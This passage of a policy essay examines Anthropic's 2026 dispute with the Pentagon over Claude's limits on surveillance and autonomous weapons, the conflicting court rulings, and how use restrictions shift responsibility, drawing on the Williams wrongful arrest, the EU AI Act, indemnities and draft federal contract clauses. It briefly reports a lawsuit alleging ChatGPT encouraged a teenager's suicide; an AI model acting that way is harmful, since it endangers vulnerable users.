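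## When the customer refuses the limit: Anthropic and the Pentagon

In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened Anthropic with a much larger loss than any company in the previous section had faced. Anthropic kept its two remaining limits, on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, and the Pentagon excluded the company from its supply chain. Anthropic then sued, which made normally private emails and memos public. Two courts have studied them and reached different conclusions about why the government acted.

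### From agreement to ultimatum

The Pentagon did not object to the limits at first. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the department included both limits throughout this period.

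That autumn the Pentagon demanded an "any lawful use" clause. From December to early March, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Under Secretary Emil Michael exchanged draft wording by email. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that Claude, if used for surveillance, might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

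Anthropic also offered some flexibility, which the Pentagon later used against it. According to Michael, the company's leaders said at a meeting on 4 December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. He later described this as a demand for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". Commanders can plan around a fixed ban, but if they have to call for an exception, they could be left waiting for a company's answer during an operation.

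The next disagreement was over a real operation, in which American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that, according to media reports Anthropic gave the court, the company had raised concerns with the contractor Palantir about the role of Anthropic's technology in the operation. Michael wrote that an Anthropic executive's question to a contractor left him unsure whether the company would "cause their software to stop working".

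The government's documents do not name the executive or explain the concern, which could have been about whether Claude could do the task or whether the operation was legal. Michael did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop the use. Before the Pentagon imposed any penalty, Amodei told it that the company had no objection to the use, and Anthropic later suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding.

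The dispute also started to become public in January, when Amodei published a long essay calling for limits on AI weapons and surveillance in democracies, and newspapers reported on the negotiations. On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. He was therefore threatening to treat Anthropic either as a danger to national security or as an essential supplier. On 26 February Amodei announced that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree.

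### The penalties

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and others to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. On 3 March, he formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate statutes. The next day, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

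Agencies began blocking Claude within hours. More than 100 business customers asked Anthropic what the penalties meant for them, and one partner switched to a rival's model for its work with the US Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the penalties, if they all took full effect, would eliminate between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related customers, and reduce its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". The July agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, so even a $2 billion loss would have been at least 20 times the agreement's annual value.

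Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March because Congress gave the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, sole authority to review decisions under one of the statutes.

| Penalty | What it required | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order, 27 February | All federal agencies stop using Anthropic's products | The District Court ruled against most of the agencies that carried it out |
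| Hegseth's public order, 27 February | Military contractors stop all business with Anthropic | The government conceded that it had no basis in statute, and the District Court ruled it unlawful |
| Designation under section 3252 | The Pentagon excludes Anthropic from contracts for national security systems | The District Court set it aside |
| Designation under section 4713 | The Pentagon and its contractors stop using Claude in the department's information systems | The D.C. Circuit upheld it |

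### Two definitions of a supply chain risk

Lawfare recounts that Congress passed section 3252 after a foreign intelligence service used malware on a USB drive to break into Pentagon networks. The statute targets "an adversary" who might sabotage a national security system, plant harmful functions in it or "otherwise subvert" it.

Section 4713, from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, is broader. It covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation, for instance to "deny" or "disrupt" its function. Both statutes require the Pentagon to find that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available.

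A supplier that openly refuses to allow certain uses doesn't look like an adversary subverting a system. But it is legally a person, and if it trains its model to refuse a task, it has arguably manipulated the product to deny a function.

### Judge Lin's ruling: unlawful retaliation

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the District Court ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She held that section 3252 concerns covert acts and hacking, not a company's open position on contract terms. The Pentagon had also skipped required steps. Its documents did not discuss any less drastic measure. Its rules assigned the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while negotiating with Anthropic. He finished it one business day after Hegseth announced the outcome.

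Lin also found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, in violation of the First Amendment. Michael's memo cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason the risk had grown. Lin thought the government's other conduct was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. Hegseth had considered declaring Anthropic essential, Michael had kept negotiating, and officials later discussed working with the company on its new model, Mythos. According to news reports, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using Mythos.

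The government replied that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused the clause quietly. Lin pointed out that the government's stated fear was that Anthropic might secretly alter a future version of Claude, whatever the contract allowed. Signing the clause would not have removed that risk. This argument is good but not conclusive, because a supplier that accepts every lawful use has less motive to sabotage any of them.

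The ruling did not require the Pentagon to buy Claude or accept Anthropic's two limits. Lin wrote that the department is "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". The department can still end its contracts with Anthropic by lawful means.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling: the motive does not matter

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, found that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk. Limits that Anthropic trains into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users, and the dispute over the operation abroad had left the department unsure whether Claude would work when needed.

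The majority accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions", but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic had argued that it cannot switch off a model once the Pentagon is using it. The judges answered that Anthropic shapes every new version, and that the department cannot use AI systems "trapped in amber". They also allowed Hegseth to make a "clean break" with the company instead of examining how each contractor used Claude.

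The two courts also disagreed about advance notice. Lin thought Anthropic could easily have corrected the Pentagon's mistaken belief about remote access if given a chance to respond. The D.C. Circuit held that the Pentagon could act first and hear Anthropic afterwards. The Pentagon sent its supporting documents on 19 March, Anthropic responded, and on 3 June Hegseth refused to reconsider.

On free speech, the majority agreed that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy but found that the advocacy had not caused the exclusion. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes the reasoning at length. Anthropic had argued for AI safety since its founding, yet the Pentagon gave it a contract in 2025, kept negotiating after Amodei's January essay, and acted only when the company refused the clause.

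Lin had drawn the opposite conclusion from much the same dates, because the penalties came a day after Amodei's public statement. That statement refused the clause and also criticised the government, so the timing alone cannot show which mattered. Michael's complaint about the press is better evidence that speech played a part. But Lin was also judging the order to all agencies and the ban on business with contractors, which went much further than the exclusion under review at the D.C. Circuit. A government might exclude a supplier over a contract term and still add penalties because of what the supplier said in public.

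The majority's concern about unpredictability applies to every large AI model. At the hearing in May, Rao called the technology a "fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. In the other case, the government conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other model of this kind. Anthropic stood out because it insisted on the two limits.

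### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson would have ruled for Anthropic because she thought section 4713 did not authorise the exclusion, so she did not reach the free speech claim. She read "manipulate" in the statute as covering only deliberately subversive and deceptive acts, because the words around it include "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". Bot Mutiny quotes her as saying that Congress did not mean the law to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, wrongly states that she thought Anthropic did fit the definition.

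In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) also criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words describe a different kind of threat. In the majority's favour, Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 where the older statute had "an adversary", which suggests it wanted the new law to reach further. But widening who can pose the risk does not necessarily change what they must do to pose it. An employee or an ordinary supplier can also commit sabotage, so the broader wording still has a purpose under Henderson's reading.

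### Where the appeals stand

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Anthropic could also appeal to the Supreme Court.

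The government had appealed Lin's temporary March order blocking the penalties. Both sides asked the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for California, to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled, and the appeal was still on hold when Lin issued her final decision in August. The exclusion under section 4713 remains in force for now. The D.C. Circuit majority wrote that it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the older statute, so both rulings can stand.

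### What the refusal changed

The Pentagon has largely replaced Claude. In early March its chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, by early September. That month a Pentagon official said the move to other suppliers was about 90 per cent complete.

The refusal may therefore have disrupted existing work for six months or more, but it hardly delayed new projects. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the penalties. If the Pentagon had wanted to start a surveillance programme that Anthropic forbade, it could have built it on a rival's model, as far as that rival's terms allowed, without first replacing Claude everywhere.

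No public record shows whether the Pentagon used AI for either forbidden purpose, before or after the dispute. According to OpenAI, Pentagon officials said they had no plans for mass domestic surveillance. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reported the military's statement that people made the final decisions in the war with Iran. Neither Anthropic nor outsiders can check these statements.

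If both statements hold for all the Pentagon's work, *p* in the earlier formula was close to zero. The limits then prevented almost no harm, but the Pentagon would also have lost almost nothing by accepting them. Both sides may have fought so hard because they were thinking about future uses. The Pentagon did not want to need a supplier's permission, and Anthropic did not want to give up its objection before it knew what the Pentagon would ask for.

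The dispute may have improved a rival's terms. Anthropic's refusal gave OpenAI's staff and customers something to compare OpenAI's deal with, and their pressure probably contributed to the wording on domestic surveillance that OpenAI added. But Google's later contract reportedly has weaker limits, and the Pentagon removed Anthropic, the supplier with the firmest published limits.

It also drew many people into a debate that would otherwise have happened in private negotiations. In the D.C. Circuit, 15 outside briefs supported Anthropic and one supported the Pentagon. Anthropic's supporters included former military leaders, 149 former judges, Catholic theologians and employees of OpenAI and Google. Few contract terms attract this much attention, though the number of briefs doesn't measure how many people agreed, since only those who felt strongly enough wrote one.

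Other companies bore part of the cost. Trade associations told Lin that their members had lost contracts and might have to re-engineer products that used Claude. The Justice Department said in court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. Even so, Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* reports that after the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. A cautious contractor may find it easier to drop Claude than to prove that it never used the model on a defence contract.

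Anthropic has probably lost less than it feared. The surviving exclusion covers Pentagon work, and other agencies may still buy from the company. When the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the exclusion in April, it called the danger "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", MeriTalk reported. The government pointed out that Anthropic's revenue grew that spring, but Lin gave this little weight because her March order had already blocked most of the penalties.

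There is little evidence that the refusal limited what the Pentagon can do, but it did change who would be responsible. If the department uses AI for mass surveillance, it will probably use another company's model. Although this does not make the surveillance less likely, it matters to anyone who believes, like Solzhenitsyn, that people should at least not let wrongdoing happen through them.

### Should a supplier have a veto?

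The case for the Pentagon starts with accountability. Voters can remove a president and Congress can cut off funding, but neither can remove Anthropic's chief executive. A company's disapproval is a poor reason for a lawful military operation to fail. Soldiers also need to know their equipment will work, and SpaceX's refusal to activate Starlink near Crimea showed how much an army can depend on one executive.

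Limits trained into a model make this harder. A commander can read a contract, but even careful tests cannot reveal every request a model will refuse. The Pentagon also uses Claude through contractors, so a refusal could disrupt a system the department bought from someone else. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) of the America First Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a "mission-critical AI vendor reserves control" over lawful military uses. Thayer also wrote the only outside brief supporting the Pentagon.

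Anthropic argues that declining to sell something is different from controlling the buyer. It named in advance two uses it would not allow, accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and offered to help the department switch to a supplier with other terms. The Pentagon could have accepted that offer, since, as Lawfare puts it, the government "doesn't need extraordinary powers to break up with a vendor". Michael bases his allegation that Anthropic wanted to approve operations on the company's offer to consider exceptions. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in the chain of command.

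A seller also knows its product's faults. A manufacturer can warn that a helicopter is unsafe to fly in icy conditions without trying to command the air force. Anthropic had tested Claude and judged it too unreliable to choose and attack targets by itself, so the Pentagon had good reason to listen.

This argument works less well for surveillance. Anthropic warned that Claude might collect too much information, but its larger worry was that AI would make mass surveillance easy while the law still allowed much of it. That is a political judgement, and a software company has no special authority on such questions. Anthropic still has the right to decline the work, just as a translator may refuse to help with interrogations without being an expert on the law of war. The government may hire another translator.

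The two positions conflict mainly when the customer already depends on the product. Before then, the customer can choose another supplier. Afterwards, it can fairly expect the supplier not to add new limits or withdraw without warning. Anthropic met most of this standard, since its limits were in place from the start and it offered an orderly transition. But it made a mistake by suggesting exceptions by telephone, because this invited the dependence that the Pentagon feared.

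The Pentagon had accepted the limits for about two years before demanding that Anthropic remove them. It was entitled to change its mind and buy from someone else, and it could reasonably want to keep Claude out of its contractors' military systems too. But its concern about reliability cannot justify trying to stop those contractors from using Claude in unrelated work.

### Incentives for the next supplier

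Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk being labelled a threat to national security too. Anthropic makes a similar argument in its request for a rehearing, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. In *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the technology trade group CCIA objects that the ruling widens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain.

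A supplier that refused a clause used to risk losing only that contract. It now also risks losing sales to every contractor that might use its product in Pentagon work. A company with mostly private customers could survive that, as Anthropic has, but a start-up that depends on defence contractors might not. Suppliers therefore have a strong reason to accept any lawful use, or to settle their limits before the Pentagon starts relying on their products.

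The ruling also discourages trained refusals and classifiers, which are the most effective kind of limit because, unlike a contract clause, they can stop a model from working. On the majority's reading, OpenAI's safeguards might fall under the statute even more clearly than Claude's, since OpenAI says it can change them at its own discretion while the Pentagon is using the model. The Pentagon does not have to designate OpenAI and has shown no sign of wanting to. But a supplier is less free to use its safeguards against a customer if they are lawful only while that customer tolerates them.

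Suppliers may also stop asking how their models are used. Anthropic had no access to the Pentagon's prompts, so asking a contractor was one of its few ways to learn how the military was using Claude. The Pentagon then cited the question as a reason to exclude the company. Another supplier's lawyers might reasonably advise executives not to ask about a military operation, which would make a forbidden use even less likely to be detected.

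If Lin's ruling survives appeal, the government cannot use section 3252 against a supplier for openly insisting on its terms, or order a general boycott because of the supplier's public statements. Suppliers could then criticise military AI with less fear of punishment, provided that they sign the contract or are prepared to lose the work.

How much a refusal hurts the supplier also depends on how badly the government wants the product. Within weeks of calling Anthropic an unacceptable threat, officials were discussing how to work with it on Mythos, whose hacking abilities obviously interested them. A supplier whose model nobody else can match may be able to keep a limit that would make an ordinary competitor lose the contract. But rivals usually catch up within months, so the supplier may not be able to keep that limit for long.

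## Who answers when a forbidden use happens

In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams outside his home, in front of his wife and two daughters, for a watch theft he had not committed. He spent about 30 hours in custody. A face recognition search had matched a poor image from a shop's security camera with his driving licence photo. The contractor DataWorks Plus had built the search system for the Michigan State Police, using algorithms from two developers, NEC and Rank One Computing. A state police analyst ran the search and sent Detroit a report that warned, in capital letters, that the match was not grounds for an arrest.

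Everyone in this chain had some causal responsibility, because their work helped bring about the arrest. Moral responsibility also depends on what each of them knew or should have known, and on what they could have done differently. Legal responsibility depends on whom a court or regulator can punish or order to pay, and the law may spare people who are plainly to blame. A use restriction that everyone ignores, like the warning on the analyst's report, does not prevent the harm, but it can still change who deserves blame and who has to pay.

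### One arrest, with and without the clause

Suppose a city police department buys a search tool that an integrator has built on a developer's AI model. The developer's acceptable use policy forbids tracking people without their consent. After someone burns a police car at a protest, an analyst uses the tool to combine months of location data, camera images and social media posts, then asks who was near the car. The model identifies a man who was at home, and officers arrest him without checking where he was.

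| Party | Part in the arrest | Without the clause | With the clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Supplied the model | Did nothing to discourage a use it could foresee | Can cite the ban, but has to explain what it did to enforce it |
| Integrator | Built the police tool | Can say it sold a lawful product | May be in breach if it did not pass the ban on |
| Department | Chose the task and made the arrest | Answers for the arrest | Answers for the arrest, and perhaps for a breach of contract |
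| Analyst | Ran the search | Broke no rule of the supplier's | Broke a written rule, which they may never have seen |

The clause does little for the arrested man unless it deters the search. In the United States, his claim against the officers depends mainly on whether they had probable cause, a reasonable basis for believing he committed the crime. Breaking a software supplier's policy does not make an arrest unlawful, and he usually can't sue to enforce a contract between other parties. The officers may have qualified immunity, which protects officials unless they violated clearly established rights. Under federal civil rights law, the city has to pay only if its own policy or custom caused the violation. The clause might help him as evidence that the department had been warned.

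It makes a bigger difference to the other parties. The developer now has a defence, and the analyst has a broken rule to explain.

### Three accounts of misplaced blame

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands". So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard, even in principle, to identify who is morally responsible for the result. Thompson would hold individuals responsible for what they did or failed to do, if it helped cause the result and they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. He rejected blaming only the person at the top or blaming the organisation as a whole.

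In the invented case, nearly everyone can claim not to have known something. The developer did not know about the search, the analyst did not know the man was at home, and the officers did not know how the model had selected him. A use restriction removes one of these excuses, because anyone who has read the ban knows the search was forbidden. But it also gives each company someone else to blame. The developer can say the integrator should have passed on the ban, and the integrator can say the department should have obeyed it.

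The anthropologist Madeleine Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where blame falls on a person who had little control over an automated system. The name comes from the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver, but here the nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology and its makers. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Its autopilot disconnected, abruptly leaving control to pilots who had little practice flying by hand at that altitude, yet much of the blame fell on them.

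The analyst could be in the same position. If the tool showed only a name and a score, and supervisors expected dozens of leads a day, the analyst had no real chance to catch the mistake. A policy that allows risky uses as long as a person reviews the result can make this worse, because it gives the reviewer responsibility for mistakes without ensuring that they can catch them. An analyst who had the evidence, enough time and the authority to reject a match would deserve much more of the blame.

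In *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, the philosophers Rubel, Castro and Pham describe how people in charge evade responsibility by laundering their agency. They use a technology or process to take some action, and let it stop others from demanding an account of the bad results. The paper's examples include Facebook's automated advertising suggestions and Uber's interface for drivers. The police department would be doing this if it answered every question about the arrest by saying that the system had identified the man. California has partly barred this excuse in court. Since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue in its defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

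A supplier can launder its agency in the same way through a contract clause. It does so if it has good reason to expect the forbidden use, sells the product without trying to find out, and later answers questions by citing its policy. The charge does not fit a supplier that had no particular reason for suspicion, used the means it had to check, and was open about what it could not see.

Google's contract with the Pentagon reportedly gives the company no veto over lawful operations. But a spokesperson told Axios that Google remained committed to a consensus against using AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. If the Pentagon used Gemini for mass surveillance and Google merely repeated that commitment, that would be agency laundering. It would be more honest for Google to admit that it had agreed to supply a model it could not control,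 and to accept some of the blame.

### A clause that moves legal duties

Under the European Union's AI Act, a restriction can change who has to make a system safe. The Act puts most duties for "high-risk" AI on the provider, usually the company that develops the system and puts it on the market. High-risk uses include some police work, such as assessing the reliability of evidence and searching recorded video for faces. The provider must manage the risks, document how the system works, design it so people can oversee it, and show that it meets the Act's standards.

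Article 25 covers what happens when someone else changes a system's purpose. Suppose a company sells an AI assistant for office work, and a police force turns it into a tool for profiling suspects. The police force becomes the provider of the new high-risk system and takes on the provider's duties. The company is no longer the provider of that system, but it normally has to supply information, technical access and other help. It is exempt from this duty if it clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system.

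This arrangement fairly assigns the duties to the party that chose the dangerous purpose. But the original provider also benefits from adding a prohibition to every contract, whether or not it tries to enforce it. A police force that ignores the prohibition must then assess the system with less help from the company that understands it best. The Act reduces this problem somewhat by separately requiring developers of general-purpose models to give documentation to companies that build on those models.

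The high-risk duties were due to apply to police systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as 2 December 2027, and the European Parliament and the Council backed that date in spring 2026. On that timetable, the police force in the example would not yet have to meet them.

The Act does not apply to systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A European army could therefore ignore a supplier's restriction without becoming a provider under Article 25. If a police force later used the army's system, even temporarily, the Act would apply to that use.

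### Indemnities and the misuse defence

An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's legal costs or losses. If the arrested man sues the developer and the department has agreed to indemnify it, the department pays for the developer's defence and any judgment. The man's rights do not change. The indemnity gives the department a financial reason to avoid the forbidden use but gives the developer less reason to prevent it.

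An indemnity is worth only what the party giving it can pay. A small integrator with $200,000 in assets can't cover a $2 million judgment, so the developer could still have to bear most of the loss. Federal agencies cannot give open-ended indemnities, so a developer keeps more of the risk when it sells to them than when it sells to businesses.

A supplier can also argue that the customer misused the product. In most US states, this defence works best against misuse that the supplier could not reasonably have foreseen. A written ban shows that the customer ignored a warning, but it can also hurt the supplier's case by showing that the supplier expected the misuse.

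OpenAI has used its terms to defend itself against a lawsuit. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued the company that August, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him and helped him plan his death. In its November response, OpenAI denied causing his death and argued that he had misused ChatGPT, citing terms that forbid minors from using it without a parent's consent and forbid anyone from using it for self-harm or bypassing its safeguards. His parents can reply that OpenAI foresaw such conversations, since it had written rules and trained its models to deal with them.

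A separate case against the chatbot company Character.AI left the law on such defences unsettled. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother whose son had died pursue product liability claims over the app's design. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before a jury decided how much responsibility the company bore.

A jury divided responsibility between the driver and the manufacturer in a case about Tesla's Autopilot. In 2019 a driver using the system in Florida bent down to find his phone, with his foot on the accelerator, and hit a parked car, killing a young woman and injuring her boyfriend. Tesla blamed the driver. The victims' lawyers argued that Tesla knew Autopilot was designed for motorways but let drivers turn it on elsewhere. In August 2025 the jury assigned Tesla 33 per cent of the responsibility. That made Tesla liable for about $43 million of the $129 million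 in compensation, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026.

The Tesla verdict suggests that a company which could have built in a technical limit cannot always shift the whole loss to a user who ignored the instructions. New EU rules go further for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Under these rules, software, including AI, is a product, courts consider how people can reasonably be expected to use it, and suppliers cannot use a contract to exclude their liability to an injured person. But the rules cover only death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, so a wrongful arrest would count only if it led to one of these harms, such as a diagnosed psychological illness. US product liability law has a similar gap, so it would probably do little for the man in the example.

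### A clause can create a duty to use it

The United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, treat a supplier's power over a customer as a reason to act. They distinguish companies that cause a harm, companies that contribute to it, and companies whose products are directly linked to it through a customer or other business partner. Under the Principles, even a company that is only linked to the harm should try to prevent or reduce it.

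The company should use its leverage, meaning its ability to change what the customer does. If it has too little, it should try to get more, for example by offering incentives or working with other companies. If that fails, it should consider ending the relationship, weighing the severity of the abuse and any harm that leaving would do.

A supplier has leverage if a use restriction allows it to suspend service. Under the principles, a developer that learned of the protest searches could not meet its responsibility by showing that the contract forbade them. It would have to enforce the contract, perhaps by demanding an explanation and then withdrawing the tool. This is harder for a supplier that has given up its right to suspend service, as Google and Amazon reportedly did for the Israeli government.

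Human Rights Watch's *Israel/Palestine* (2025) applied the principles to Microsoft after the company switched off some services it provided to the Israeli military. The organisation and five partners called this a positive step, but asked Microsoft to re-examine all its contracts with Israeli authorities and, where a service was contributing to abuses, to suspend it and end the relationship. They argued that Microsoft, which publicly endorses the principles, should have been investigating more thoroughly all along because the risk of serious abuse is higher in a conflict.

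The principles are not law, so the arrested man could not sue under them. The EU turned parts of them into binding duties in its 2024 directive on corporate due diligence, but those duties do not generally extend to how customers use a product. Following the principles can also hurt a company. Anthropic reportedly asked Palantir about the operation in Venezuela, which is the kind of question the principles encourage, and the Pentagon held it against Anthropic.

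### Moving responsibility can reduce harm

Moving responsibility can help prevent harm, although critics of use restrictions often assume it achieves nothing. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should often place the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. In the protest case, that is probably the police department. An officer could have asked the man where he was or spoken to his neighbours, while the developer had no case file and could not have interviewed anyone.

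Suppose the tool gives the department 1,000 names a year, and 20 of them would lead to wrongful arrests if nobody checked them. Checking a name takes an officer an hour, so at $50 an hour, checking them all costs $50,000. If the checks prevent 15 of the 20 arrests, and each wrongful arrest does $100,000 of harm, the department prevents $1.5 million of harm for $50,000. Holding the department responsible can make sense when, as in this invented example, its checks cost much less than the harm they prevent.

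The checks are worth their cost to the department only if it has to pay for enough of the harm. If only 2 per cent of wrongful arrests lead to a full payment, the checks save it $30,000 on average, which is less than they cost. For the checks to be worthwhile, the department would have to expect to pay in more than about 3 per cent of cases. Legal immunities, secrecy and victims who cannot afford a lawyer can keep the rate below that. A clause that moves responsibility to such a department protects the supplier without making the department more careful.

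Detroit did have to pay Williams $300,000, under a June 2024 settlement in which it also agreed to new rules. Its police may no longer arrest someone solely because of a face recognition match, or because a witness picked that person out of a line-up that followed directly from a match. The analyst had urged much the same caution more than five years earlier, but the department adopted these rules only after a lawsuit. There is no public count of how many wrongful arrests the rules have prevented.

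Who should be held responsible may also depend on what the developer can see and stop. If the developer hosts the model and can see hundreds of searches aimed at protesters, it should share responsibility with the police department, because it can stop all of them at once while each officer can check only one arrest. A developer that cannot see the searches has a better claim not to be held responsible, unless it chose not to see them.

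### The federal contract clause

Governments can also use contracts to prevent suppliers from setting limits. On 6 March 2026 the General Services Administration released a draft clause for AI contracts, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*. It would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use an AI system for "any lawful Government purpose" for the length of the contract. It would also have barred the system from refusing requests because of the supplier's "discretionary policies", but would not have required the supplier to retrain the model. A supplier would therefore probably have had to remove a classifier that enforced its own policy, but might have been able to leave trained refusals in place.

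The draft would have overridden any conflicting commercial terms, including a developer's acceptable use policy, and made the prime contractor responsible for its AI supplier's compliance. An integrator usually has to pass a developer's restrictions on to the government, but under the draft it would have had to answer to the government if the developer enforced them. "Eyes off" rules would have let the supplier's staff read government data only when strictly necessary to run the service or respond to incidents. That would have protected sensitive records but made forbidden uses very hard to detect.

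Parts of the draft would have made it easier to hold officials to account. Suppliers would have had to provide audit trails summarising how a system reached its answers, and to report changes that weakened its safeguards. An agency and a supplier could also have agreed to change the licence for a particular order. This would have let a cautious agency accept a restriction, but the supplier would have had to persuade each agency separately.

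Americans for Responsible Innovation expressed "grave concerns" about the draft, including the irrevocable licence, in its *Response to GSA Draft AI Procurement Clause* (2026). GSA postponed the clause to a later update of its purchasing catalogue and extended the comment period to 3 April, according to GovWin's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026).

A much narrower version followed in June, and GSA took comments on it until 3 August. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the government may use the model only for the purposes and work defined in the contract or order, and gets only the model's commercially available features. This leaves more room for a use restriction. The new version also replaces the prime contractor's general responsibility for its supplier with separate terms for four roles: the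 company that develops the model, the one that runs it, the one that adapts it and the one that delivers the finished service. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), of the law firm Holland & Knight, note that these duties apply to companies that may not be party to the main contract. Defining the roles in advance should reduce the problem of many hands, at least among the suppliers.

### Bills in Congress

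Several members of Congress want to put limits on the Pentagon's use of AI into law. *AI Guardrails Act* (Office of Senator Elissa Slotkin, 2026) summarises a March bill that would prohibit three uses, including launching nuclear weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Responsible Statecraft reports that the third is killing with autonomous weapons without appropriate human judgement and supervision. It describes the surveillance ban as covering spying on people in the United States without a legal reason. If a legal reason means any reason existing law accepts, the bill might not stop an agency from analysing location data it had bought.

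Senator Adam Schiff's Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act deals more directly with who answers for a strike. His office announced the bill on 8 June in *Schiff Introduces Comprehensive Legislation to Enact Commonsense Guardrails* (2026). It would require a clear chain of command, and it also addresses domestic mass surveillance. MeriTalk reports that a designated human commander would keep ultimate authority over any use of force involving autonomous or semi-autonomous weapons that use AI, and that the Pentagon would have to record how it chose targets.

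The most likely route into law is the defence bill that Congress passes every year. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the version that a Senate committee approved on 10 June. It would let commanders use autonomous weapons, but only if people can supervise, stop and take manual control of them. The Pentagon would have to record the data and logic behind target selection, and keep a database of failures and near misses. The bill would not let AI decide to launch a nuclear weapon. Its protections against domestic surveillance are less specific than those in other Democratic senators' bills.

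The House version would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy on autonomous weapons. The new policy would need procedures for identifying the commanders or operators responsible for authorising, supervising and ending each use of force (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026, *The NDAA*). This would make it harder for those involved to blame someone else. But naming an operator who cannot understand or stop the system would only create a "moral crumple zone", where a person takes the blame for a failure they could not prevent. The Senate's requirements for manual control and monitoring data would help prevent that, so the two versions would work better together.

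The House passed its defense authorization bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). Eight days earlier, the Senate had failed to get enough votes to begin debate. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the full House's bill with the Senate committee's version. *Democrats push to remove US-Israel tech measure from defense bill* (Ioanes, 2026) reported that senators were arguing over another part of the bill on 12 November.

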